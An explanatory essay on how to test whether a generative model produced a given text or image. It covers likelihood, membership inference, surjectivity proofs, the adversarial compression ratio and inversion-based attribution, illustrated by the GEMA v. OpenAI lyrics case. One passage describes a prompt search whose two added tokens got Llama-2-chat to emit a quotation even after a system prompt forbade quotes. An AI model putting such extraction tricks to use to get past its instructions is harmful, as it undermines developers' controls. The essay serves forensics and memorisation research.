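# Testing whether a model could have produced a given output

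## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or code after training on many existing examples. Someone may want to know whether a particular model could have produced a given item, such as a picture or a paragraph. An artist may suspect that a picture came from a certain image generator, and a company may have to answer for an insult that a user attributes to its chatbot. Researchers have developed three families of test for such questions. Inversion is a search for an input that makes the model produce the item. Output likelihood is the probability that the model gives to the item. Membership inference is a test of whether the item was in the model's training data.

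Suppose a screenshot shows a chatbot giving a user the full text of a copyrighted song. The songwriter blames the developer, who denies that its model wrote the text. A similar dispute reached Munich Regional Court I in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), where the music-rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT short questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and filed screenshots of the answers. OpenAI objected that the lawyers had provoked the answers by trying the prompts several times and by setting up custom versions of the chatbot as experts in song lyrics. It also said that nearly all the answers were invented text rather than faithful reproductions. The court found mostly for GEMA, and the case is under appeal.

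"Your model produced this" can mean at least four things:

- The possibility claim: some input makes the model give this output. Any such input is a pre-image of the output, whether or not anyone ever used it.
- The ordinary-use claim: people who use the model in the normal way would get this output with noticeable probability.
- The training claim: the item was in the model's training data.
- The occurrence claim: this model gave this output on this occasion.

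### Why one claim doesn't settle another

Most chatbots will repeat a text that the user pastes in. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested this on OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a language model with public training data. They used 3,000 passages from the training data and 3,000 from outside it, and the model repeated both kinds at the same rate. So a user can paste in a lyric written after the model was trained and get a genuine screenshot of the chatbot producing it. The possibility and occurrence claims are then true, but the training claim is false, and nobody without the text would have got the chatbot to produce it.

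That is why the mere possibility that a model could produce an output means so little. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, compare it to the way Microsoft Word has every letter needed for *Hamlet*, though nobody can retrieve the play from Word without typing it in.

The training claim can be true while the ordinary-use claim is false. Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was in the training data of Meta's Llama models, yet when Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few sentences, the model continued with a different story that used some of the book's character names. Thousands of further attempts did no better. By contrast, a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was enough for the same model to generate a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. The model had memorised that book. Memorisation is the encoding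 of specific training data in a model's weights strongly enough that the data can be recovered, and extraction is getting the model to reproduce it. Successful extraction is evidence that a model was trained on a text, but failure is only weak evidence that it wasn't, since a better method may succeed later.

A screenshot of a model reproducing *Harry Potter* may be fake, even though the model was trained on the book and will reproduce it when given the right few words. Anyone with a copy can type a page into a mock-up of a chat window. *Was it Slander?* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with insults, where a user publishes an offensive reply but withholds the prompt.

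A model that produces a short text in ordinary use hasn't necessarily trained on it. OLMo 2 32B completed Wikipedia passages with the exact next ten tokens (words or pieces of words) about 24% as often when the passages were outside its training data as when they were inside it. A model could produce a ten-word refrain made of stock phrases without having trained on the song. GEMA argued in Munich that coincidence becomes negligible beyond a certain length, which is surely right for a whole lyric but much less clear for one line.

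A chatbot can also look a song up on the web and give a lyric that its model never trained on. GEMA's lawyers anticipated this and switched off web search in their custom chatbots.

All four claims name a particular model. Courts also face the vaguer question of whether any machine wrote the text. Pfitzer (2026), in *Songtext geschützt trotz KI*, reports a Frankfurt appeal ruling of October 2026 on a singer who had used another woman's lyric and argued that copyright didn't protect it because an AI had written it. The singer's side offered a detector's score of 77% for AI authorship, which did not persuade the judges. Attribution means deciding which model, if any, generated an item. It requires more than such a score, because the score does not identify a particular model.

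### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens. Its weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts. They stay fixed unless the developer trains the model further. The program uses the weights and the user's prompt to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 100%. A decoding scheme then picks one token. The program appends that token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one until the reply is complete.

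Whether a model could have produced a given output depends partly on the decoding scheme, the rule for choosing each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling draws at random among the k most probable tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. The temperature setting makes improbable tokens more or less likely to be drawn. When the scheme involves chance, a random-number generator makes the draw. The seed is the generator's starting value, and the same seed gives the same sequence of random numbers.

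The likelihood of an exact text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed after the prompt and all earlier tokens. For a prompt *x* and a text *y* of *m* tokens,

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\times \dots \times P(y_m \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{m-1}).$$

A text's likelihood is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. If a model gives every token of a 50-token verse a probability of 0.9, the verse has a likelihood of about 0.005, or one in 200. At 0.99 per token, the likelihood is about 0.6. A likelihood is defined only for a given prompt and decoding scheme. Under greedy decoding, every text has a likelihood of either 1 or 0. Under top-k sampling, a single token outside the top k makes the likelihood 0. A developer can therefore be right that its chatbot, as configured, cannot produce a certain lyric in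 answer to a certain question, even though the same weights would occasionally produce it under a less restrictive decoding scheme.

How small a probability can be and still support the ordinary-use claim depends on the number of attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a definition of extraction from earlier work that is based on this formula. If a chatbot gives the lyric once in 1,000 replies to some question, a developer who asks it 50 times has a 95% chance of never seeing the lyric, and needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A user who did get the lyric still has a genuine screenshot. Much smaller probabilities can also matter when testing for memorisation. Cooper and colleagues tested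 50-token passages from books on Llama 3.1 70B and found that probabilities around 10⁻²¹ can be high enough to indicate memorisation, because comparable passages from outside the training data scored lower still. At a billion attempts per second, a passage with that probability would take about 30,000 years on average to appear.

"Ordinary use" also needs a stated set of prompts, and the parties in Munich disputed which prompts count. The court held that a user who provokes an output may take over responsibility for it, but that simple questions like those GEMA's lawyers asked don't amount to provocation.

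Lemley and Cooper point out that products such as ChatGPT and Claude combine the model with other software, including filters that can hold back text the model has generated. Reruns can differ even under greedy decoding, because different hardware or numerical precision occasionally changes which token has the highest probability. The model may also no longer be available. OpenAI, for example, withdrew GPT-4, one of the two models at issue in Munich, from its German chatbot more than six months before the judgment.

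### How an image generator produces pixels

Many image generators, Stable Diffusion among them, work in two stages. The program starts from random noise, which the seed determines, and a generation process guided by the prompt turns that noise into a latent, a compact array of numbers. A decoder then turns the latent into pixels. Wang, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *How to Trace Latent Generative Model Generated Images without Artificial Watermark?*, write the whole thing as

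$$x = D(C(p, n)),$$

where *p* is the prompt, *n* the noise, *C* the generation process and *D* the decoder. The decoder is one half of an autoencoder. The other half, the encoder, does the reverse job and compresses pixels to a latent.

A tester can try to invert the generator in two ways. One is to look for a prompt and noise that lead to the image, which is hard partly because the tester doesn't know the settings the user chose for the generation process. The other is to look only for a latent that the decoder turns into the image. The decoder is deterministic, so the tester doesn't need to know the user's choices at the earlier stage. In practice the tester rarely gets back the exact image and so measures the reconstruction error, the distance between the image and the closest version of it that the model can rebuild. An error below a chosen threshold counts as a sign that the image came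 from the model. Because this second method tests only the decoder, it can't distinguish between generators that share an autoencoder, so Wang and colleagues limit their method to models that don't share their autoencoder with others.

Their terminology shows how easily the four claims can be confused. They formally define a "belonging" of a model as any image in the model's output space, which is the possibility claim, but then describe belongings as the images that the model generated, which is the occurrence claim. Their experiments use the second sense, which is the useful one. They made the images themselves and counted an image as a belonging if the model under test had generated it.

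### What the tester can see

The choice of test depends on the tester's access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines white-box access as full access to the system, including weights, activations (the intermediate results of the computation), gradients (which show how a small change in the input would change the output) and the ability to train the model further. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Partial access, where the tester sees the logits or the probabilities computed from them, lies in between.

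| Access | What the tester sees | What the tester can run |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients | Inversion guided by gradients; exact likelihoods under any decoding scheme; membership inference from likelihoods or internals |
| Logits only | Scores or probabilities of tokens | Likelihoods, if the interface will score a text that the tester supplies; membership inference from those likelihoods; slower prompt searches guided by the scores |
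| Answers only | Finished text or images | Repeated sampling to estimate how often an output appears; attempts at extraction; crude prompt searches and membership inference |

According to LG München I, the log-probabilities available through OpenAI's API do not account for temperature or sampling, so they describe the model rather than the chatbot people use. Answers-only access is better suited to the ordinary-use claim. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists as an advantage of black-box audits that their results reflect how the system behaves in practice. But these tests are limited by sample size. If the lyric does not appear in 1,000 tries, its probability could still be as high as about 0.3%.

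Even white-box access typically excludes the training data, so a tester with all the weights must still infer whether the lyric was there, unless the developer opens the dataset. (In Munich the court could treat the training claim as fact.) The occurrence claim is harder still to test. Even if a tester finds a pre-image, measures a high likelihood and shows that the lyric was in the training data, the screenshot may be a forgery. A record of the session is direct evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives such records their own access level, which it calls grey-box. These are the logs and prompts that a company holds when it runs another firm's model without having the weights. Other authors use "grey-box" for access to probabilities, so the term is ambiguous.

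### How to measure a test's errors

A test gives each item a score and flags items that score above a chosen threshold. The false positive rate is the share of items without the tested property that the test wrongly flags. If a test for Stable Diffusion flags 10 of 1,000 images that Stable Diffusion did not generate, the rate is 1%. The true positive rate is the share of items with the property that the test correctly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so researchers often report the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. If the same threshold flags 700 of 1,000 images that Stable Diffusion did generate, the test has a true positive rate of 70% at a false positive rate of 1%.

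AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a test's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the chance that the test scores a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A test can have a high AUROC and still perform badly at strict thresholds. If 5% of unrelated images score higher than every generated image, and the other 95% score lower than every generated image, the AUROC is 0.95. But a threshold strict enough to let through only 1% of unrelated images catches no generated images. For an accusation against a particular person or company, the relevant figures are the true positive rate at a low false positive rate and the base rate, which is the share of true cases among the items tested.

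A false positive rate also depends on which items are used as unrelated controls. For example, an image test can rule out photographs more easily than pictures from a sister model. Cooper and colleagues ask for controls that match the suspect item in source, format and length and that were certainly not in the training data. They also ask testers to fix the target rate before looking at the scores. They show that with *N* controls, their test cannot certify a false positive rate below 1/(*N* + 1), so with 99 control lyrics the lowest rate it can certify is 1%.

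## Whether any input exists that gives the output

The possibility claim is that, for a model *f* and an output *y*, some input *x* satisfies *f*(*x*) = *y*. This is the easiest of the four claims to satisfy, because one such input, called a pre-image, is enough, however strange it is. A function is surjective if every *y* has a pre-image. If a model is surjective, the possibility claim is true of every lyric, insult or picture it could be accused of producing, so proving the claim for one item gives no information specific to that item.

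### Why many networks can reach every output

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025, since revised) proved in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that many common network designs are surjective for nearly all settings of their weights. The result cannot cover every setting, because a network whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every input. They call a design "almost always surjective" if, for all weight settings outside a set of measure zero, the network reaches every output outside a set of measure zero. A set of measure zero takes up no volume, just as a line drawn on a dartboard takes up no area. Training involves a good deal of randomness, and Jiang and Haghtalab argue that it is exceedingly unlikely to end exactly on one of the exceptional settings.

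Their central proof concerns pre-layer normalisation, a standard component of modern networks. Networks compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales a vector so that its length stays below a fixed limit, however long the vector was before. A block with pre-layer normalisation puts the normalised vector through some continuous function *f* and then adds the original vector back:

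$$g(x) = f(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + x.$$

The proof that *g* reaches every target *y* goes as follows.

1. The normalised vector has limited length and *f* is continuous, so the length of *f*(LN(*x*)) never exceeds some number *M*.
2. Finding an *x* with *g*(*x*) = *y* is the same as finding an *x* with *x* = *y* − *f*(LN(*x*)). Call the right-hand side *F*(*x*).
3. The length of *F*(*x*) is at most the length of *y* plus *M*. So *F* maps a ball slightly larger than that into itself.
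4. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, every continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was. At that point *x* = *F*(*x*), and therefore *g*(*x*) = *y*.

The idea is easier to see with single numbers in place of vectors. Suppose *f* can shift the result by at most 3 in either direction, and the target is 10. An input of 7 gives at most 10 and an input of 13 gives at least 10. Because the output changes continuously with the input, some input from 7 to 13 gives exactly 10.

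The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is a stack of such blocks. If each block can output any vector, so can the stack, because one can work backwards from the target one block at a time. The same argument covers diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step, as long as the solver is deterministic (it adds no new noise along the way). Each step adds a correction to the current array of numbers, and the network that computes the correction normalises its input first. So for any target array, some starting noise leads to it.

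Stable Diffusion still can't produce every picture. Its diffusion process produces a latent, which is then decoded into pixels. In the original version, a latent has 16,384 numbers, while a picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values. Even at 32 bits per latent number, there are at most 2^524,288 latents for about 2^6,300,000 possible pictures, so nearly all pictures have no latent that decodes to them exactly. The software must also be able to draw the required starting noise. A program with 64-bit seeds has at most 2^64 starting points for each prompt, and the noise that Jiang and Haghtalab proved to exist will almost never be among them.

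### The GPT-2 experiment

Jiang and Haghtalab also searched for such inputs in practice, using GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. A language model normally converts each prompt token into an embedding, a vector that training has fixed for that token. Jiang and Haghtalab instead chose the embeddings directly. They worked through the target sentence one position at a time, each time starting from a vector of zeros and adjusting it over 200 steps of gradient descent until the model's last layer gave the vector that decodes to the wanted token.

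The paper tested 20 sentences from *New York Times* articles of 2025, which GPT-2 cannot have seen, and 25 strings of random words. The procedure found inputs that made GPT-2 produce all 45, taking about ten seconds per token on one data-centre chip. The longest news sentence had 37 words. The paper advises caution in inferring from an output alone that a text was in the training data, especially when the input is unlike anything in normal use.

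The warning is sound, but the experiment is very different from a chatbot reciting a lyric. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and the experimenters used at least 768 freely chosen numbers to select each token in the sentence, so all the information about the sentence came from the experimenters. They also supplied the input at every position, whereas in ordinary writing each new token becomes part of GPT-2's next input.

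The theorems have limits that matter for any dispute over a chatbot:

- They assume free control of the embeddings. A typed prompt can only select from the model's fixed vocabulary, so the language result doesn't carry over to typed prompts.
- They don't cover step-by-step generation. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that if a transformer's output vector becomes its next input, the second output always lies within a fixed distance of the first. Pairs of outputs further apart than that are out of reach.
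- They depend on the normalisation and on adding the original vector back. Softmax attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, is not almost always surjective on its own. For a substantial range of weights, a small first output forces a limit on the size of the second.
- They prove that an input exists, and say nothing about the cost of finding it.

### What sampling adds

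Random sampling from the whole vocabulary also makes it trivial to claim that some input can produce the output. Softmax never turns a finite score into a probability of exactly zero, so every string of tokens has some chance of appearing after every prompt.

A program with no language model in it can do the same. If it picks each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, it gives any particular 50-token verse a probability of about 10⁻²³⁵, so it "could have produced" every such verse, including those nobody has written yet. A probability of 10⁻²¹, which can be evidence of memorisation in Llama 3.1 70B, is also tiny, but it is more than 200 orders of magnitude larger. The evidence is in the size of the probability, and a later section covers how to measure it.

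Truncated sampling can make an output impossible. Suppose a model gives 59 tokens of a 60-token verse a probability of 0.99 each, and the remaining token has a probability of 0.001 and ranks 41st at its step. Sampling from the whole vocabulary produces the verse about once in 1,800 attempts. Top-k sampling can produce it with k = 41 but not with k = 40. So a developer who says its chatbot cannot have given a certain reply has to show what the sampling settings were at the time. That impossibility also applies only to that prompt, since another prompt might move the token up to third place.

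Jiang and Haghtalab stress that greedy decoding might never produce a text that has a non-zero probability under sampling. Their result does apply to greedy decoding, though, at least for a single token. If a token's vector is sufficiently distinct from those of the other tokens, some input embedding makes that token the model's top choice, with a probability arbitrarily close to 1.

### Conditions that might make "could" informative

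One remedy is to count only some pre-images. The mildest restriction is that the input must be text a user could type. This excludes the GPT-2 result, since almost no embedding chosen by gradient descent corresponds to a token. But it still allows the copying prompt, in which the user pastes in the output and asks for it back. As Jiang and Haghtalab point out, anyone who does this must already know the text, and so cannot extract hidden information from the model that way. Banning prompts that contain the output would not help much, because the user could paste the text backwards or in a simple cipher and ask the model to restore it.

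Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed a condition that does exclude copying, namely that the prompt must be shorter than the output. Their adversarial compression ratio for a model *M* and a text *y* is

$$\mathrm{ACR}(M, y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}, \qquad x^* = \text{the shortest } x \text{ with } M(x) = y,$$

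where the bars count tokens and *M*(*x*) is the model's greedy output. If the shortest prompt for a 30-token verse has 10 tokens, the ratio is 3. If it has 40, the ratio is 0.75. Schwarzschild and colleagues call a text memorised when the ratio exceeds a threshold, which they set at 1 in their experiments. The reasoning is that if a short prompt yields a longer text, the rest of the text must have come from the weights.

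One of their examples is a 16-word quotation that begins "Imperfection is beauty, madness is genius". They instructed Llama-2-7B-chat, an open chatbot from Meta, to supply a famous quote, and used a search algorithm to add tokens to the instruction. Adding the two tokens "Iron imper" was enough to produce the quotation. The quotation has at least 19 tokens including punctuation, so the ratio of output to input tokens is above 9 if only the added tokens count, and perhaps 2 or 3 if the instruction counts as well. When a system prompt forbade famous quotes, the chatbot refused, but a different pair of short additions still produced the same quotation.

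The ratio can therefore reveal a text that a model no longer gives when asked. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on invented author profiles and then trained it to forget 5% of them, a process called unlearning. After 16 steps of unlearning, the model completed none of the forgotten answers exactly, yet a considerable share still had ratios above 1. The ordinary-use claim was now false for those answers, but short inputs could still produce them.

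On Pythia-1.4B, a small model with public training data, 47% of famous quotes had a ratio above 1. None of the 100 random token strings used as controls did, nor did any of the control sentences from Associated Press articles published after the model's training. The news sentences are better evidence than the random strings, because hardly any random string could pass the test, whatever the model. Under greedy decoding each prompt has one output, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 there is only about one shorter prompt for every 50,000 strings of a given length.

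After ChatGPT paraphrased the famous quotes, 11% of them still had ratios above 1. Those paraphrases were presumably not in Pythia's training data, which predates ChatGPT. A short prompt can apparently steer a model that has memorised a sentence to a close variant, so a ratio above 1 doesn't prove that the exact wording was in the training data. When Schwarzschild and colleagues used a stricter threshold, comparing the ratios with those of SMAZ, a compressor for short English strings, far fewer texts counted as memorised.

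A short prompt can also produce a long text that the model has not memorised, as when "Count from 1 to 1000" yields thousands of tokens. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge this and confine their claims to creative works, so it is unclear whether the test works for patterned text such as tables and much program code. The search also finds only an upper limit on the length of the shortest prompt. A low measured ratio may just mean that the search missed a shorter one. For a long prompt, the search can take around ten hours on a single graphics card.

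For testing what a model could have produced, the larger problem is that the condition excludes too much. When a chatbot condenses a 2,000-word email into 50 words, it produces them in ordinary use from a prompt much longer than the output. The same is true of an insult at the end of a long, heated conversation. The adversarial compression ratio tests for memorisation, and a low ratio does not show that the model didn't write a given text.

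Another condition is that the prompt must be natural, meaning that a person might plausibly type it. This would exclude "Iron imper", although that prompt revealed something real about Llama 2, and allow "please repeat the following paragraph", which reveals nothing. People also type things that look unnatural, such as error logs and half-finished code, and attackers paste in gibberish because it works. Naturalness matters more to the ordinary-use claim.

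The last candidate criterion is that a model could have produced a text only if someone could find a suitable prompt with reasonable effort. Anyone who has the text can meet this criterion with the copying prompt, and finding the GPT-2 inputs took only ten seconds per token, even for random words. The effort required also depends on who is searching and with what tools. A prompt that is out of reach for a songwriter with a laptop may be easy to find for a laboratory that has the weights, and a better algorithm next year would change the verdict on an output from this year.

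None of these conditions alone makes the possibility claim very informative. A tester would do better to report which input worked, how long it was relative to the output, how it was found, and how the same search performed on texts the model cannot have seen.

### How hard it is to find a pre-image

Finding an input that gives a particular output is sometimes feasible, so a successful search is not necessarily remarkable. Theorists have studied this problem mainly for generators built from ReLU layers, simple network layers that replace negative numbers with zero. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (Lei, Jalal and colleagues, 2019) showed that a single such layer is easy to invert with linear programming, a fast, standard method. With several layers, the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every case in a reasonable (polynomial) time unless P = NP, which most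 computer scientists doubt.

*On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (Duman Keles and Hegde, 2023) shows why the question is hard by building a network from a k-SAT problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions with k alternatives each. With true as 1 and false as −1, the neuron for the condition "A or B or not C" computes −A − B + C − 2 and replaces a negative result with zero. It gives 1 if the condition fails, which happens when A and B are −1 and C is 1, and 0 otherwise. With one neuron per condition and a second layer that adds them up, the network outputs 0 exactly when the assignment satisfies every condition. Deciding whether any input makes this network output 0 therefore solves the k-SAT problem.

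From this they derived a more precise bound, that deciding whether an exact pre-image exists for a generator with *n* inputs takes time on the order of 2ⁿ in the worst case, roughly as long as trying every combination. They proved similar bounds for approximate inversion, where the output only has to come close to the target, the version that matters for images. All these bounds assume the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) or its stronger form (SETH), two conjectures that k-SAT has no algorithm much faster than exhaustive search.

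Both conjectures were refuted in October 2026. OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes them, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another, in which the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. The bounds of Duman Keles and Hegde have therefore lost their support, but they may still be true. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that a false hypothesis can have true consequences. The construction also only turns k-SAT into inversion, so a faster method for k-SAT doesn't automatically give a faster method for inversion.

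The refutation makes no practical difference to a tester. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The NP-hardness result of Lei and colleagues still stands because it didn't depend on either hypothesis. So does a related result by Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), who proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a given two-layer ReLU network with a single output number is surjective.

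These results concern the worst case, and real models may be far from it. Lei and colleagues also proved that when a generator's weights are random and each layer is larger than the one before, an algorithm recovers the exact input in polynomial time with high probability. Trained weights are not random, so the proof doesn't establish this for real generators, but the 45 successes out of 45 on GPT-2 also suggest that real models can be easier than the worst case. Jiang and Haghtalab make a similar point about security, that an attacker needs to succeed only on some targets.

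The difficulty of finding a prompt also affects the two sides of a dispute differently. An outsider who has only the text must search for a prompt, and a failed search is weak evidence that none exists. A user who kept the prompt doesn't need to search, because anyone with the same model and settings can check it by running it, once under greedy decoding or many times under sampling.

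## Recovering the input of an image generator

A search for a prompt is clumsy because words can only change in jumps. The latents and noise that an image generator starts from are numbers, which can change by tiny amounts. A tester with white-box access can compute how a small change in each number would change the picture, and then shift all of them so that the picture moves closer to the one in dispute. The usual procedure is:

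1. Pick a starting latent, often at random.
2. Run the generator to get a picture.
3. Measure the distance between that picture and the disputed image, for example the average squared difference between their colour values.
4. Compute the gradient of this distance with respect to the latent, and move the latent a little way downhill.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few hundred times or more, then compare the remaining distance with a threshold.

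For a generator *M* and an image *x*, the search tries to solve

$$i^* = \arg\min_i L(M(i), x),$$

where *L* measures the distance between two images and *i* ranges over the possible inputs. The distance that remains, *L*(*M*(*i*\*), *x*), is the reconstruction error. A belonging image is one that *M* did generate, so at least one input gives exactly that image and the error should be close to zero. For a photograph or another model's picture it should be larger.

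### Attribution with generative adversarial networks

Researchers developed this search when the leading image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a latent, typically 100 to 512 random numbers, into a picture, and the discriminator learns to tell these pictures from real ones.

Creswell and Bharath (2018), in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*, used inversion to find out what a GAN had learned, not to trace pictures. They ran the search on ten models trained on handwritten characters, shoes or celebrity faces. Some red shoes with laces were reconstructed without them, which suggests that the model could not represent laces. They also pointed out that although a latent always gives the same picture, several latents may give that picture, so a successful search need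 not find the latent that someone used. An unconstrained search can also end at a latent that the generator's random draw would almost never produce, so they added a penalty for improbable latents.

In *Source Generator Attribution via Inversion*, Albright and McCloskey (2019) used the search to test which generator made a picture. They searched several generators whose weights they had for the latent that best reproduced a given picture, then assigned the picture to the generator with the smallest error. Since a search can get stuck, they ran it 10 or 20 times per picture from different random starts and kept the best result. A generator that turns 512 numbers into about three million colour values can reach only a thin surface in the space of all pictures. Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so the surfaces of two generators are very unlikely to coincide.

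They first tested the method on pairs of tiny generators of handwritten digits. When one had trained only on odd digits and the other only on even ones, the method separated their outputs almost perfectly, even though the even-digit generator could make a good copy of a 9. In the hardest pair, both generators had trained on the same digits in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. The method still assigned more than 70% of the digits to one of the two with very high confidence. On 1,500 faces from three GANs, it was right for every picture from SAGAN and SNGAN and for 95% of those from ProGAN. In the ProGAN failures they show, the search had visibly got stuck and the rebuilt faces were poor.

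This method always names one of the candidates, so it assumes that the true source is among them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On Attribution of Deepfakes*, tested what happens when it isn't. With the true source present, they correctly attributed 97.6% of 6,000 faces to ProgressiveGAN, StyleGAN or StyleGAN2. When they added nine close relatives, made by training each of the three a little further, accuracy across all twelve models fell to 91%. When they removed the true source from the candidates, the method picked a model of the same design for 98% of 1,200 pictures. This helps an investigator identify the family of models a picture came from, but a developer can be blamed for a picture from a copy that someone else has trained further. Zhang and colleagues argue that the offender, not the original developer, should answer for such a copy.

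They also compared the latents they found with those used to make the pictures. None of the 18,000 searches ended with a latent closer to the original than the one it started from, even when the rebuilt picture was close to the target. The search found other inputs that gave nearly the same face.

Diffusion models and other newer designs have since superseded these GANs, so the accuracies are a poor guide to current pictures.

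### Why a larger search space weakens the test

A low reconstruction error is informative only if the search had little freedom. Pividori, Grinblat and Uzal (2019), in *Exploiting GAN Internal Capacity for High-Quality Reconstruction of Natural Images*, tested this on BigGAN, a large GAN trained on photographs of many kinds of object. A search over latents rebuilt 1,000 generated pictures almost exactly. For 1,000 real photographs, it found only pictures with related content that differed substantially. With the search limited to latents, the error therefore separated the two groups well.

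They then searched for values at the output of the generator's first layer, which has 10 to 100 times as many numbers as the latent. This time the search reconstructed real photographs with errors similar to those for generated pictures. But no latent produces most combinations of first-layer values, so the search was matching the photographs with pictures that the generator could never produce in normal use.

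If a latent can produce an image, so can some setting of the first layer's activations, and the same holds from each layer to the next. The set of reachable images therefore never shrinks as the search moves towards the output. At the output, the tester chooses the pixels directly, so every image has an error of zero.

StyleGAN, a face generator from NVIDIA, converts the latent into a list of 512 numbers, called *w*, and feeds the same *w* into 18 places in the network. *Image2StyleGAN* (Abdal, Qin and Wonka, 2019) searched for a separate *w* for each place, 9,216 numbers in all. This search rebuilt a photograph of Barack Obama faithfully and made recognisable copies of cats, dogs, cars and paintings, even though the generator had been trained only on human faces. Searching for a single shared *w* did not give reasonable results.

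The error in the copies was about four times as large for cars as for faces, and about eleven times as large for paintings, so a strict error threshold might still exclude cars and paintings. A threshold would work less well on a real photograph of a face, which is the kind of image a dispute over a face generator would involve.

StyleGAN also takes random noise at each layer, which it uses for fine detail such as single hairs. *Image2StyleGAN++* (2019) describes a search that adjusts this noise after the search over *w*. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, it reduced the typical pixel error from about 25 to less than 2 in the best cases. Zhang and colleagues argue that anyone who controls the inputs to StyleGAN's last layer can make it output any picture. Their argument does not establish this for the style inputs, because each of those sets one value for a whole channel and cannot control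 individual pixels. But the noise inputs have a separate value for each pixel, and the results with noise search are close enough to the claim that testers should not let the search adjust the noise.

Restricting the search and making the remaining space easier to search can keep the test informative. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) searched for a single *w* for the whole network. They also adjusted the noise inputs, with a penalty that discouraged the noise from carrying parts of the picture. They trained their new generator, StyleGAN2, so that a step of a given size in *w* changes the picture by about the same amount wherever the step starts, and found that they could then reliably attribute a generated image to its network.

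A tester can also check whether the recovered latent is an ordinary one. Wulff and Torralba (2020) found in *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* that small changes to the latents recovered for images unlike the training data badly distorted the picture. They modelled the distribution of ordinary latents and used it to keep the search among them. Their aim was better image editing, but the same check would help a tester discard latents that the model would never draw on its own.

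### RONAN: testing one model without a list of suspects

*Alteration-free and Model-agnostic Origin Attribution of Generated Images* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents RONAN, a method that needs no list of candidate generators. The tester generates 100 images with the model under test, inverts each one from a random start and records the errors. The tester then inverts the disputed image and checks whether its error is in the usual range for the model's own images.

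Simple pictures complicate this, because almost any generator can rebuild a plain background with a small error. RONAN therefore divides the error by the error that a second, unrelated model *M*ᵣ leaves on the same image:

$$A'(M, x) = \frac{A(M, x)}{A(M_r, x)},$$

where *A* is the reconstruction error. In one pair of dog pictures, the errors under Stable Diffusion 2.0 were 0.0078 for a photograph and 0.0005 for a generated picture. The second model's errors were 0.029 and 0.022, so the calibrated errors were about 0.27 and 0.02. In the whole experiment, which had only 20 pictures of each kind, calibration cut the number of wrongly flagged photographs from seven to three.

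The threshold comes from Grubbs' test, a standard statistical test for outliers. RONAN flags an image as belonging if

$$\frac{A'(M,x) - \mu}{\sigma} < c,$$

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the calibrated errors on the 100 generated images. The constant *c* depends on the number of images and the chosen significance level. With 100 images and a level of 5%, it works out at about 3.2.

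The 5% level sets how many of the model's own images the test misses, not how many other images it falsely flags. Wang and colleagues take "this image is not from the model" as the hypothesis to reject, which would normally make 5% the limit on false positives, but they compute the cut-off entirely from images that are from the model. The false positive rate therefore depends on which other images are tested. It averaged about 5% in their experiments but varied widely. RONAN flagged none of 100 real photographs for a small GAN. For a consistency model, a newer type of generator, it flagged 24 of 100 photographs from the training data and 11 of 100 similar photographs from outside it. With samples of this size the gap is only suggestive, but it may mean that a model rebuilds its training images more easily than other photographs. If so, a flagged picture might have been training material rather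 than an output.

Wang and colleagues also proved that the errors of belonging and non-belonging images never overlap, assuming that the model always gives the same output for the same input and that the search always finds the best input. If the model generated *x*, some input gives *x* exactly, so the search finds an input with zero error. If no input gives *x*, every input leaves an error above zero.

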